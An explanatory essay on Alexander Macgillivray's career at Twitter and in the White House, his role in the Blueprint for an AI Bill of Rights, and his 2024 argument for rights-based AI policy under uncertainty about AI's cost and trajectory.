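# Alexander Macgillivray on rights-based AI policy

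## Macgillivray's career and his White House posts

Alexander Macgillivray, who goes by "amac", is a lawyer and technologist. He was Twitter's general counsel from 2009 to 2013 and later served as a deputy chief technology officer in the White House under both President Obama and President Biden. Under Biden he helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a nonbinding document from October 2022 that sets out five protections for people affected by automated systems.

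The Blueprint is an example of rights-based AI policy, which starts from the protections owed to people affected by an AI system rather than from the system's size or capability. Under such a policy, a tenant whom a screening program turns down might have a right to an explanation and a human review, however small and simple the program. Macgillivray's own contribution to the debate is to argue that uncertainty about how costly or capable AI will become is no reason to put off dealing with current harms, such as the wrongful arrests AI systems have already caused.

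Macgillivray's views carry weight because he has received government demands for user data as a company lawyer and has worked as an official with the people who make them. He is not a machine-learning researcher, and his career gives him no special authority on what AI systems will be able to do.

### Google and Twitter

Macgillivray designed his own major in reasoning and decision-making at Princeton, then earned a law degree at Harvard. He also holds a New Jersey certificate to teach elementary school. The first legal job listed in FOSI's *Alexander Macgillivray*, a short biography from his Obama years, is litigator at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. He later became deputy general counsel for products and intellectual property at Google. There, according to Data & Society's *Alexander “amac” Macgillivray*, he created the role of product counsel, a lawyer who works inside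 the team that builds a product so that legal questions can come up while the design can still change.

He moved to Twitter in 2009. He had first turned the job down because, he later told an interviewer, he thought the service was "just all about the Kardashians" and what people ate for lunch. As general counsel he also ran public policy, communications, corporate development, and trust and safety, which decides what users may post and what happens when they break the rules. He was therefore responsible both for Twitter's own limits on speech and for its response when a government wanted something from its users.

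The best documented of those demands came from the criminal investigation into WikiLeaks, the website that had published classified US documents. On December 14, 2010, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Twitter to produce records on several people connected with the site. They included Jacob Appelbaum and Rop Gonggrijp, both computer security experts, and Birgitta Jonsdottir, a member of Iceland's parliament. Prosecutors wanted names, addresses, payment details, and the times and internet addresses of their connections. Under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that governs such requests, prosecutors needed only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause required for a search warrant. The judge accepted that disclosing the order to anyone would seriously endanger the investigation, so she sealed it and barred Twitter from revealing it.

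Three weeks later she lifted the seal, and Twitter told the users. The courts' accounts differ on who asked her to lift it. O'Grady (2011) writes in the district court's opinion, *In re Application of the United States of America for an Order*, that Twitter made the motion and the government consented. Gregory (2013), in the appeals court's opinion of the same title, writes that the government made it. O'Grady cites the unsealing order, so his version is probably right. Twitter also got the demand narrowed. In the *Government's Response to Objections of Three Twitter Subscribers* (2011), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia describes an agreement of January 12, 2011, under which prosecutors would take data about private messages only if the messages passed between the four accounts at issue.

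The users then tried to have the order thrown out, but O'Grady upheld it in November 2011, and the appeals court refused their remaining requests, for access to sealed records, in January 2013. Twitter had won them notice of the order and a chance to argue against it. Macgillivray defended that aim under his own name in a company post of January 28, 2011, *The Tweets Must Flow* (biz and amac, 2011; the usernames belong to Twitter co-founder Biz Stone and Macgillivray). He and Stone promised that Twitter would try to notify users before handing over their information, "so they have a fair chance to fight the request".

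His part in the court case is less certain than his part in the post. The Atlantic Wire's *Twitter Resists WikiLeaks Subpoena* (2011) relayed a journalist's judgment that it was "reasonable to assume" he had led the challenge to secrecy or played a significant role in it. A 2012 New York Times profile, reprinted as NDTV's *Meet Twitter's free speech defender*, credited him without qualification with challenging the Justice Department. As head of the legal department, he would at least have had to approve the challenge.

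In 2012 Twitter fought a second demand, a subpoena from Manhattan prosecutors for more than three months of tweets and connection data belonging to Malcolm Harris. He was one of 700 Occupy Wall Street protesters whom police arrested on the Brooklyn Bridge in October 2011, and he was charged with disorderly conduct. The state trial court held that Harris had no standing to object because the data belonged to Twitter, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supported him. That left Twitter as the only party able to resist, and it did so for months. On June 30, 2012, the judge ordered the company to comply, and it appealed. Another Twitter lawyer, Ben Lee, made the public case, writing that "Twitter users own their tweets," as ABA Journal's *Twitter Lawyer Announces Appeal in Tweet, Argues Users Have Standing* reported. ACLU's *Twitter Forced to Hand Over Occupy Wall Street Protester Info*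 records that the company gave the material to the judge in September under threat of criminal and civil contempt.

Both disputes were about procedure, specifically whether a person learns that someone wants his data and whether he can contest the request. The Blueprint's five protections also include notice to the person affected, but this is only a resemblance.

Macgillivray was open about the commercial side of defending users. He told the Times that a reputation for it mattered to how people chose between Twitter and other services. The company's record was not clean, however. In the summer of 2012 it suspended Guy Adams, a British journalist who had been attacking NBC's Olympics coverage, after a Twitter employee advised NBC, a business partner, to file a complaint. Macgillivray had the account restored and apologized in public, as NDTV recounts. Earlier that year, Nieman Lab reported,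 Twitter had adopted a policy of blocking tweets only in countries whose governments called them illegal. Many users called this censorship, but it also let Twitter obey many governments' laws without applying any of them beyond that government's own border.

### Two periods in the White House

Obama named Macgillivray deputy US chief technology officer on September 4, 2014. Rampton (2014) reported in *President Obama names former Google, Twitter officials to White House tech jobs* that Macgillivray would work on big data, privacy, intellectual property and other internet issues. He stayed until 2017.

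When Rozenshtein, Perault and colleagues (2024) asked Macgillivray what had surprised him most about government, in the podcast interview *AI Policy Under Technological Uncertainty*, he said partly that it had been "a surprise to be allowed inside at all". He said the positions he had taken in industry "weren't anti-government stances, but they were pro-user stances", and that they had made life in government a little harder. He gave the example of encryption. He had taken part in Twitter's purchase of what became Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and he later sat in meetings where officials discussed the trouble law enforcement has reading encrypted messages. Todd Park, the outgoing chief technology officer, had advised him not to remake himself into what he thought government wanted, and he found the advice good.

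Between his two government posts, Macgillivray co-founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who do the kind of work he had overseen at Twitter, and joined the Biden transition team. Biden appointed him principal deputy chief technology officer in December 2021. FedScoop's *Former Obama administration tech policy leader joins White House OSTP* reported that his priority was to enlarge the team of technologists and that he would help find a chief technology officer to work under. Biden never filled that job, and Macgillivray "effectively ran" the office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023). Besides AI, his portfolio included privacy, cryptocurrencies, platform regulation, wireless spectrum and web accessibility.

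MeriTalk's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Macgillivray Steps Down* reported his announcement that his last day was June 8, 2023. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who had been a deputy chief technology officer since that February, succeeded him. OSTP's (2023) staff list as of October 2 has her in his old post and does not include him.

Macgillivray left office nearly five months before Biden signed his executive order on AI (the 2023 order), the best-known AI measure of the Biden years, at the end of October 2023. He may have had an early hand in it, since work on such an order can start long before the signature. But he held no office when officials settled its terms, so the order is poor evidence of what he thinks. Much the same caution applies to the voluntary commitments, the safety promises that leading AI companies made to the White House from July 2023, with no legal penalty for breaking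 them. His portfolio did include a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies earlier that year.

### What his office could and could not do

Both jobs were in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president on the effects of science and technology. Obama created the post of chief technology officer there on his first full day as president. OSTP is small for the range of subjects it covers, which includes polar science and cancer. Its October 2023 staff list has about 140 names, counting interns, fellows and consultants.

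The chief technology officer's team advises on technology policy, such as privacy law, encryption and network neutrality, and tries to make the government's own technology work better for the people who depend on it. "You're not really in charge of writing or running any code," Macgillivray told Rozenshtein and colleagues; the job was to think about the architecture and bring capable people into government. During his first stint, under Obama, the team was often the only one with a technical background. By the later Biden years, he said, the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council had strong technologists of their own, and his office had to work out what it could still add.

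The team cannot make rules that anyone outside government must follow. Macgillivray thinks the United States should "of course" have a national privacy law. He held that view while advising two presidents, but only Congress can pass such a law, so he was still asking for one in July 2024, a year after he left.

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, and it is the strongest instrument short of the Constitution. It can bind companies and private people as well as the government, courts enforce it, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. The Stored Communications Act is a statute, so Twitter could bargain over the WikiLeaks order but could not ignore it. Statutes also authorize agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to write regulations, which are binding as long as the agency stays within the authority Congress gave it. Agencies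 have had less freedom to interpret that authority since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

An executive order, the president's instruction to the executive branch, is weaker. Agencies have to carry it out, but it can reach a private company only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president or an agency. The next president can cancel it with a signature, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the 2023 order. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, is narrower still. It tells federal agencies how to run their own affairs, including their use of AI, and a company is likely to notice it only when selling to agencies.

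The Blueprint is nonbinding guidance and, by its own disclaimer, "does not constitute U.S. government policy" (quoted in HR Policy Association, *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022). Such guidance has effect only if someone with more power takes it up, whether an agency, a state legislature, Congress, or a company that finds it useful. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2026) defend a version of this division of labor, in which agencies that know a particular field govern it, with shared tools for assessing risk and more technical staff of their own.

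### Whose views the record holds

Macgillivray's record on AI comes in three kinds, and they are unequal as evidence about the man.

Macgillivray's government work is his most consequential and the hardest to credit to any one person. MeriTalk listed the Blueprint among the AI work he led, and Bloomberg Law reported that he helped write it. But the Center for American Progress's *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI* states that Nelson, then a senior OSTP official and for a time its acting director, led the drafting, the public and interagency review, and the adoption. The think tank employed her when it wrote that, but the timing supports its account, since OSTP had begun the project before Macgillivray arrived in December 2021. The accounts are compatible if he led his own team's share. Such documents also pass through many offices before release, and an official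 who signs one may have lost arguments over its contents. They are therefore good evidence of what he was willing to help produce, but weak evidence that he agreed with any particular sentence.

Macgillivray published an essay with Lawfare, a legal and policy site, in the early summer of 2024. He signed it alone, a year after leaving office, when he had no administration's position to defend. So where it conflicts with a government document, the essay is the better guide to his opinion.

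The July 2024 interview and his later posts are also in his own words, but looser ones. The interviewers chose the questions and supplied some of the vocabulary, so his agreeing with one of their terms doesn't show that the idea was his. A machine made the transcript, which at one point gives his first name as "Alexandra", so its exact wording may not be reliable. The posts are informal, and a remark in one may record only what he thought that day.

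## Government documents and statements he shared in

### How OSTP made the Blueprint, and what it covers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came out on October 4, 2022, a year after the office announced it would develop "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world". During that year the office co-hosted six panel discussions, on subjects from criminal justice to health care. It also requested written comments on biometric technologies, such as face recognition, and received 130. Respondents included Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, and the Innocence Project, which works to free the wrongly convicted. Two listening sessions drew about 300 people. Officials also met with companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and with civil rights and worker groups.

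A short statement at the front sets out the five protections. A much longer technical companion gives the reasons for each, the steps OSTP expected developers and users to take, and examples from existing law and practice. OSTP officials Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer suggested in their launch post that project managers could use the framework as a checklist and that parents could take questions from it to school administrators.

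The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. These include privacy, voting, housing, jobs, health care and government benefits. An automated system is almost any software that makes or aids decisions, collects data or interacts with people, apart from background infrastructure such as web hosting. The test applies regardless of a system's size, cost or sophistication, so it would cover a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants but not an advanced chess program. OSTP chose this test because technical definitions of AI keep changing and because simple tools can also do harm.

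### The health-care algorithm

One harm described in the Blueprint is documented well enough to test all five protections against it. In the 2010s, many American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program of this kind, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

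The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The researchers checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick on average, as they would be if the program were unbiased. The program failed this test. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

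This happened because the program's maker had trained it to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and the health system treated them worse. The program predicted costs accurately: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients cost $4,995. It therefore underestimated Black patients' medical need relative to that of White patients.

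The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers got this figure from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The new models they trained changed the share less. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black under a model trained to predict costs and 26.7 percent Black under one trained to predict chronic illness.

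The finding held beyond one hospital when the program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mix of health and cost cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. These results are now dated and don't show how the software hospitals use today performs. But the case did shape the Blueprint. OSTP described the case twice and had Obermeyer speak on its health-care panel.

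### What the five protections would have required

The protection for safe and effective systems places most of its demands on the developer. Before release, the developer should consult the people a system will affect, test it in conditions close to real use, and compare it with the human procedure it would replace. Whoever runs the system should then monitor it, let independent evaluators examine it, and be ready to withdraw it. The health-care algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. But OSTP also called for particular attention to whether the outcome a system predicts is valid for its purpose. A developer who followed that advice would have had to justify using cost to measure need.

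Protection from algorithmic discrimination covers unjustified differences in treatment or results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected traits. Developers should search their data for proxies, which are facts that stand in for such a trait, and test for disparities both before release and during use. If they find a disparity, they should look for a less harmful model, and reconsider using the system if they can't fix the problem. This protection fits the case best because comparing illness at equal scores would have exposed the gap, though comparing costs at equal scores would have shown almost no difference. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) makes the related point that standard measures of fairness need care in medicine, where patient groups and the consequences of error differ.

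To protect privacy, a developer should collect only the data a specific purpose strictly needs, ask for consent in plain language, and limit how long anyone keeps the data and what else they do with it. Health data needs stricter treatment, including ethical review of any use that might limit a person's access to care. Such a review might have caught the problem. Limits on data alone would not have, and they could have made the bias harder to find, because the researchers needed each patient's race and medical records to measure it. OSTP's partial answer was to keep demographic data for bias tests separate from the data the system itself uses.

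Under the notice and explanation principle, people should know that a system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them. In high-stakes settings, developers should use only models transparent enough to explain in advance. With this information, a patient could have learned that the hospital was ranking him by expected cost, and might well have objected. But he could not have seen a racial pattern in his own score, and many of the patients passed over for the program probably never knew it existed.

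The protection for human alternatives, consideration and fallback lets people opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and get timely human review when it fails or they want to appeal. The reviewer needs training and the power to change the result. At the hospital, doctors already had a say in enrollment, but their input made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. OSTP did call for training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

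In this case, the developer's duties would have provided most of the protection. The rights that patients have to exercise themselves would have helped little, because the harm was visible only when groups were compared.

### Who deserves the credit

Nelson has the strongest claim to credit for the Blueprint. The Center for American Progress and UVA School of Data Science's *Former Top White House Technology Official Talks AI at UVA* both credit her with leading its development. She and two colleagues signed the launch post. Macgillivray did not sign it and is not listed among the OSTP officials who opened the six panels.

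In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, Macgillivray (2024) disclosed only that he was "part of the team that wrote the Blueprint". The record is consistent with this but doesn't show which passages he wrote or argued for. He also thanked Nelson for reading a draft of the essay.

The Data & Society biography lists the Blueprint as part of his White House portfolio, along with a meeting of AI chief executives and the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academic researchers computing power and data that few besides large companies can afford. He was responsible for the work in his portfolio, but his staff may have done much of it.

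The meeting took place on May 4, 2023, when Vice President Harris and other officials met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21, seven companies announced the voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Macgillivray writes that he worked on the commitments in government, which must have been before the announcement, because he had left office six weeks earlier. He also writes that they "in no way obviate the need for broader regulation", which is fair, because the commitments apply only to companies that sign them.

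Macgillivray does not claim a part in the 2023 order. His essay mentions it as something President Biden "rolled out", and his biography omits it. He readily disclosed his part in the Blueprint and the commitments, so his silence suggests that he had no large part in the order. He is connected to it indirectly through two projects from his portfolio, because the order drew on the Blueprint and directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the research resource.

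### His remarks of May 2023

On May 9, five days after the meeting with the chief executives, Macgillivray spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that was opening an AI center. CSIS's *Launch Conference* (2023) lists his keynote between messages from Microsoft and Accenture executives.

According to MeriTalk, he told the audience that the Blueprint had come out "before the most recent generative AI stuff really hit the floor" and that its contents "hold really well today". He said the "gold standard" was to "build laws and regulations that will last through technological evolution". He thought it was too soon to say what new requirements agencies would face, but said the government would not be starting from scratch, since it had the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards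 and Technology.

ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the Blueprint. The Blueprint's principles have lasted better than its instructions for carrying them out. The scope test holds up well because it doesn't depend on any particular technique. The technical companion had also already covered apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, a harm that better image generators have since made easier to inflict. But much of the detail assumes a system with one known purpose. A general chatbot has countless uses, so a developer can't test it in conditions close to real use, and nobody can make a large language model fully transparent.

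Macgillivray's job involved some loyalty to his own administration's document, but a year later he returned in his essay to the idea that rules should survive changes in technology.

### The critics and the replies

The most obvious objection to the Blueprint is that it isn't binding. The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel executives, described it as a step back from the White House's original call for a bill of rights. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) pointed out that voluntary guard rails can hardly work while some companies insist on releasing products as fast as possible.

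The administration replied that agencies would act under existing laws. Officials told Axios they expected enforcement sector by sector, with the housing department, for example, investigating algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) listed first steps, including stronger Labor Department enforcement of rules requiring employers to report surveillance of union organizing. It also included guidance on hiring software and disability law that two agencies had issued in May 2022, five months before the Blueprint. In such cases the legal force came from older statutes, and the Blueprint mostly served as a guide for agencies and the public.

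Civil liberties groups worried more about the exceptions. The Blueprint states that it does not limit any lawful government activity, including policing and intelligence work, and police may withhold notice to protect sources and methods. A federal judge had accepted a similar argument when she sealed the WikiLeaks order to Twitter. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* collected the reactions. ReNika Moore of the ACLU called the principles an important step but said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs". The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the government to make its own systems meet the same goals.

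OSTP answered in the text that agencies remain subject to the courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing policies such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. That answer is weak for policing, because police may have the most room to set aside the Blueprint's protections, even though wrongful arrests after face recognition errors are among its own examples of harm.

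Some in industry thought the Blueprint would do more harm than good. The complaint has some force because the Blueprint is so broad that even a small firm with a simple hiring tool would face pages of expected consultations, independent evaluations and public reports. OSTP responded that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm. It also argued that strong car safety standards had helped innovation, and some of its panelists had said that companies wanted clear guidelines. Proportionality is a sensible answer, but it leaves each firm to guess how much is enough. A wrong guess has few consequences while the Blueprint stays voluntary. The objection matters more when legislatures copy the Blueprint's ideas into law, as some states have done.

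### The 2023 order and what is left of it

Biden signed the 2023 order on October 30. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety, and named the Blueprint as one source for them. The practices included public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice, monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. OMB issued its memo in March 2024. Agencies had to stop using any AI system that did not comply by December, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

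The memo was the closest the Blueprint came to having binding force, and it applied only to the government. Macgillivray called it "a good start" but objected that it left out significant kinds of government activity, which he didn't name. National security systems, which the memo exempted, are a likely candidate. If he meant those, he shared some of the civil liberties groups' worry.

The order also required companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report to the government on their training and safety tests. That requirement depended on the amount of computing used to train a model rather than on the system's effect on people, which is the Blueprint's test.

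President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting requirement and any work under the order that agencies had not finished. The revocation alone did not cancel the OMB memo or affect the Blueprint, which had no legal force. The Blueprint is still on the archived Biden White House website.

OMB replaced its memo in April 2025 with one that gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI: testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, trained human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. The new memo dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination, to notify people of adverse decisions, and to let them opt out where practicable. So within government, parts of the Blueprint's protections for safe systems and human review outlasted the order, while notice and protection from discrimination were weakened the most.

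In late 2026, the federal protections that still apply to private companies are mainly statutes older than the Blueprint. Lenders must tell many rejected applicants why they were turned down, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers employers that use hiring software. The Affordable Care Act forbids racial discrimination by health programs that take federal money. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. Those rules cover practices that are neutral on paper but fall harder on one group, as the health-care algorithm did without using race.

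## His 2024 essay on making AI policy under uncertainty

Macgillivray's Lawfare essay of May 29, 2024 sets out in full his case for making policy without knowing how costly or capable AI will become. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he wrote it because people in AI debates kept talking past one another, each relying on unstated guesses. He had once asked a leader in the field why more computing power would keep making models better. The leader replied that it always had and asked why it would stop, and Macgillivray didn't know either.

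### The two unknowns

Uncertainty about cost makes it unclear who will be able to build advanced AI. Macgillivray wrote that a modern model made from scratch cost more than $100 million, and that leading companies expected later ones to cost billions, then tens of billions. Only a few organizations could compete at those prices. But engineers could also start from a model that someone else had made public. The team behind Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, did this for $300 and claimed results not far below the best systems of the time. AI might end up as tightly held as nuclear weapons, as widespread as encryption software, or somewhere in between.

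The two prices differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but they cover different things. The $300 covered only adjusting a finished model with conversations that people had already had with ChatGPT, and Meta had spent far more to train that model. The quality claim came from a rough test with another AI model as the judge. Vicuna is good evidence that developers can imitate a leading system cheaply once someone else has built it. Macgillivray saw this limit and asked whether such a system could ever overtake the one whose conversations it had learned from. He mostly treats the two prices as signs of alternative futures, though both can be true at once, with a few rich companies building the leading systems and many others imitating them for less money.

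Trajectory uncertainty is about which capabilities AI will gain and when. For more than a decade, more computing and more data had produced better models. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than 66 times as many. Macgillivray wrote that three more generations of such growth would need a large share of all the computing power on Earth for a significant time.

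Macgillivray left out the arithmetic. If each generation needs 67 times the computing of the last, the third after GPT-4 needs about 300,000 times as much as GPT-4 did, or roughly 6 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations. A million chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second continuously, would take about 200 years. But the total depends heavily on what counts as a generation. Macgillivray also estimates that GPT-3.5 used more than eight times the computing of GPT-3, and three jumps of eight would need only about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, which the same chips could finish in four months. His figures show that growth at the GPT-4 rate could not last long, but they don't show when progress would slow.

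Even if models improved steadily overall, the trend could not be used to predict which abilities would come next. Macgillivray's example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, where models did no better than chance until, without warning, they did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that giving partial credit makes progress look smoother. Their argument weakens his example more than his point about predicting abilities, because a policymaker mostly cares about when a model can do the whole task.

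### The rules he draws from them

Because the future cost of AI models is uncertain, Macgillivray doesn't want rules that depend on whether there are few developers or many. He thought the voluntary commitments and controls on current choke points were important. But a policy built around a few large companies would fail if models became cheap, and its requirements would be wrong for the small developers who replaced those companies.

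He concludes that because AI's trajectory is uncertain, policy should give significant attention to current harms, which can be identified without a forecast. His examples are the health-care algorithm, nonconsensual intimate images and wrongful arrests. He says policymakers should be "extremely skeptical" of AI in areas such as policing, housing and insurance, and hold it to a higher standard there. Some chief executives predict that later systems will respect people's rights better. Macgillivray replies that nobody knows when or whether that will happen, so the law should hold today's developers and users to that standard. He also expects surprises, and wants lawmakers to revise their rules repeatedly rather than try to write final ones.

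His model for such rules is the US fuel economy standards. In 1975 Congress ordered carmakers to raise the average efficiency of the cars they sold to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, without knowing whether the companies could do it. It left the engineering to them. The Department of Transportation set targets for the years in between and advised on what was realistic. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled from 1975 to 2022.

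The standards also stagnated from 1985 to 2011, which is 26 of those 47 years. Macgillivray concedes this, and told his interviewers that politics had got in the way. The stagnation is a serious flaw in a model he chose partly for its flexibility. For several years Congress barred the department from tightening the standards, and in 2025 it cut the fine for missing them to zero. The history supports setting a target before industry knows how to meet it, but gives much less support to the hope that an agency will keep a rule up to date. Fair treatment by a tenant-screening program is also much harder to measure than fuel economy, which is a single number that a laboratory can determine.

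For AI, Macgillivray would have Congress set specific rights that anyone who builds or uses an AI system must respect. These rights would serve the same role as the mileage target. An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices across much of the economy, would enforce them. Congress would give the agency money and any extra authority it needed, and the agency would work out detailed benchmarks with companies and other interested groups.

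Mulligan, his successor in office, and Bamberger have since argued against a central AI regulator. They write that aviation was a new industry when Congress created an agency for it, but AI is a tool for industries that already have regulators. A few very rich companies with similar interests could easily capture a central AI agency. It would also know less about medicine or housing than the agencies already in charge, and companies might use its general rules to escape stricter specific ones.

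Choosing the Federal Trade Commission avoids part of this problem because the agency doesn't focus on a single industry, but it would still lack specialist knowledge. A trade lawyer might never notice that cost is a poor measure of illness, so health regulators would still need a large role. Macgillivray allows for this by also calling on policymakers to enforce existing laws.

### Whether uncertainty favors waiting

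In the July 2024 interview, Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised the possibility that government should do nothing until people better understand what they are regulating. Macgillivray replied that copyright law and a patchwork of privacy laws already apply to AI, even if copyright's exact application is unsettled, so people have to decide whether they like the rules they have. He would prefer stronger individual rights and more freedom for agencies to adapt. His reply is a good answer to the view that waiting is neutral, but it doesn't show that new rules would be better than the old ones, which companies and courts at least know how to apply.

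Rozenshtein then suggested a compromise in which government would hold off on most direct rules and concentrate on meta-regulation, such as gathering information and building its own expertise, so that it could regulate well later. Macgillivray agreed that government needs this, especially transparency and better ways to assess AI systems, so that officials can tell quickly which future they are in. But he thought government should do more, because there is "plenty we do know right now".

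He supported this with a psychology experiment he half remembered from his student days, probably one that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992. They asked students to imagine being offered a cheap vacation in Hawaii just after a hard exam. More than half would buy it if they had passed, and more than half if they had failed. But among students told that the result was not yet out, only about a third would buy it. Most would pay $5 to wait for the result before deciding, even though it would not change what many of them did.

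Macgillivray worries that AI policy will go the same way. He wants people to work out what they would do if AI turned out one way or the other. A federal privacy law is probably desirable in both cases, so Congress should pass one now. The reasoning is sound, but it covers only measures that are right in every likely future. Licensing large-model developers might work if there were five and be hopeless if there were five thousand. For a measure like that, finding out more first can be worth the delay, and Rozenshtein's compromise looks stronger.

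Matt Perault, the other interviewer, asked about small firms. He had been reading federal guidance on generative AI, with roughly 60 pages of tables, and could not see how a small team would carry it out. The guidance was voluntary, but some in industry expected it to become mandatory. Macgillivray replied that if a single training run costs billions, compliance is a "very, very small rounding error" for anyone who can afford one. He conceded that if models are cheap, regulating well is a much bigger question. He suggested matching the regulatory burden to how developers build a model or to its effect on people, and said nobody wanted to pursue a student doing homework.

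His answer is convincing for companies that train large models, but he says less about the companies that use them. A small landlord who buys a screening program owes applicants the same duties whether the model behind it cost $300 or $3 billion. Rights-based rules are designed to cover such users, so the burden on small businesses depends mostly on how much paperwork each right requires.

### Harms too severe to await evidence

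Macgillivray's argument is weaker for harms that may leave no time to learn. After a wrongful arrest, police and lawmakers can find out what went wrong and change the rules. If AI helped someone make a novel bioweapon, a risk he names, the first clear evidence might be an outbreak. Even a small chance of that can justify burdens today, since a 1 percent chance of a million deaths means 10,000 deaths on average. Uncertainty about future harms is a reason to deal with current harms too, but it does not make the future harms smaller.

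His partial reply, which he gave to Rozenshtein, is that today's problems would also exist at a larger scale if AI developed further, so work on them now would carry over. That is plausible for discrimination or surveillance, but experience preventing wrongful arrests would help little against a pathogen. He also wrote that regulation must not depend on a future capability existing, but a law against an unprecedented catastrophe has to rest on some guess about AI's capabilities.

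In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, start from similar uncertainty and take Rozenshtein's compromise much further. They think AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so they think a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late. They would accept a 95 percent chance that the money spent on a given measure is wasted. Rozenshtein later discussed the proposal with them in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026).

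If AI progress stalls, most of what Winter and Bullock want becomes redundant, as they admit, but a right to contest an automated decision is still useful. If progress is very fast, that right does little against the worst dangers, and a government with skilled staff and legal authority is much better placed to deal with them. The two approaches are compatible, and Congress could fund both.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whose phrase "normal technology" Mulligan and Bamberger borrow, argue for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think society should prepare to limit damage, for example by strengthening computer defenses, instead of relying on keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them. They doubt that anyone can restrict models for long once many people know how to build them. Their approach fits Macgillivray's refusal to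 assume a concentrated market, and it addresses severe harms more directly than his does. Its weakness is that some attacks may do too much damage before any defense takes effect.

### Both unknowns in late 2026

Two and a half years after the essay, the best models cost far more to build. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI showing that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), published the same month as Macgillivray's essay, forecast runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Companies' total spending has risen faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances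 of AI*.

Yet the followers have stayed close. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter because their developers publish the numbers that training produced. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

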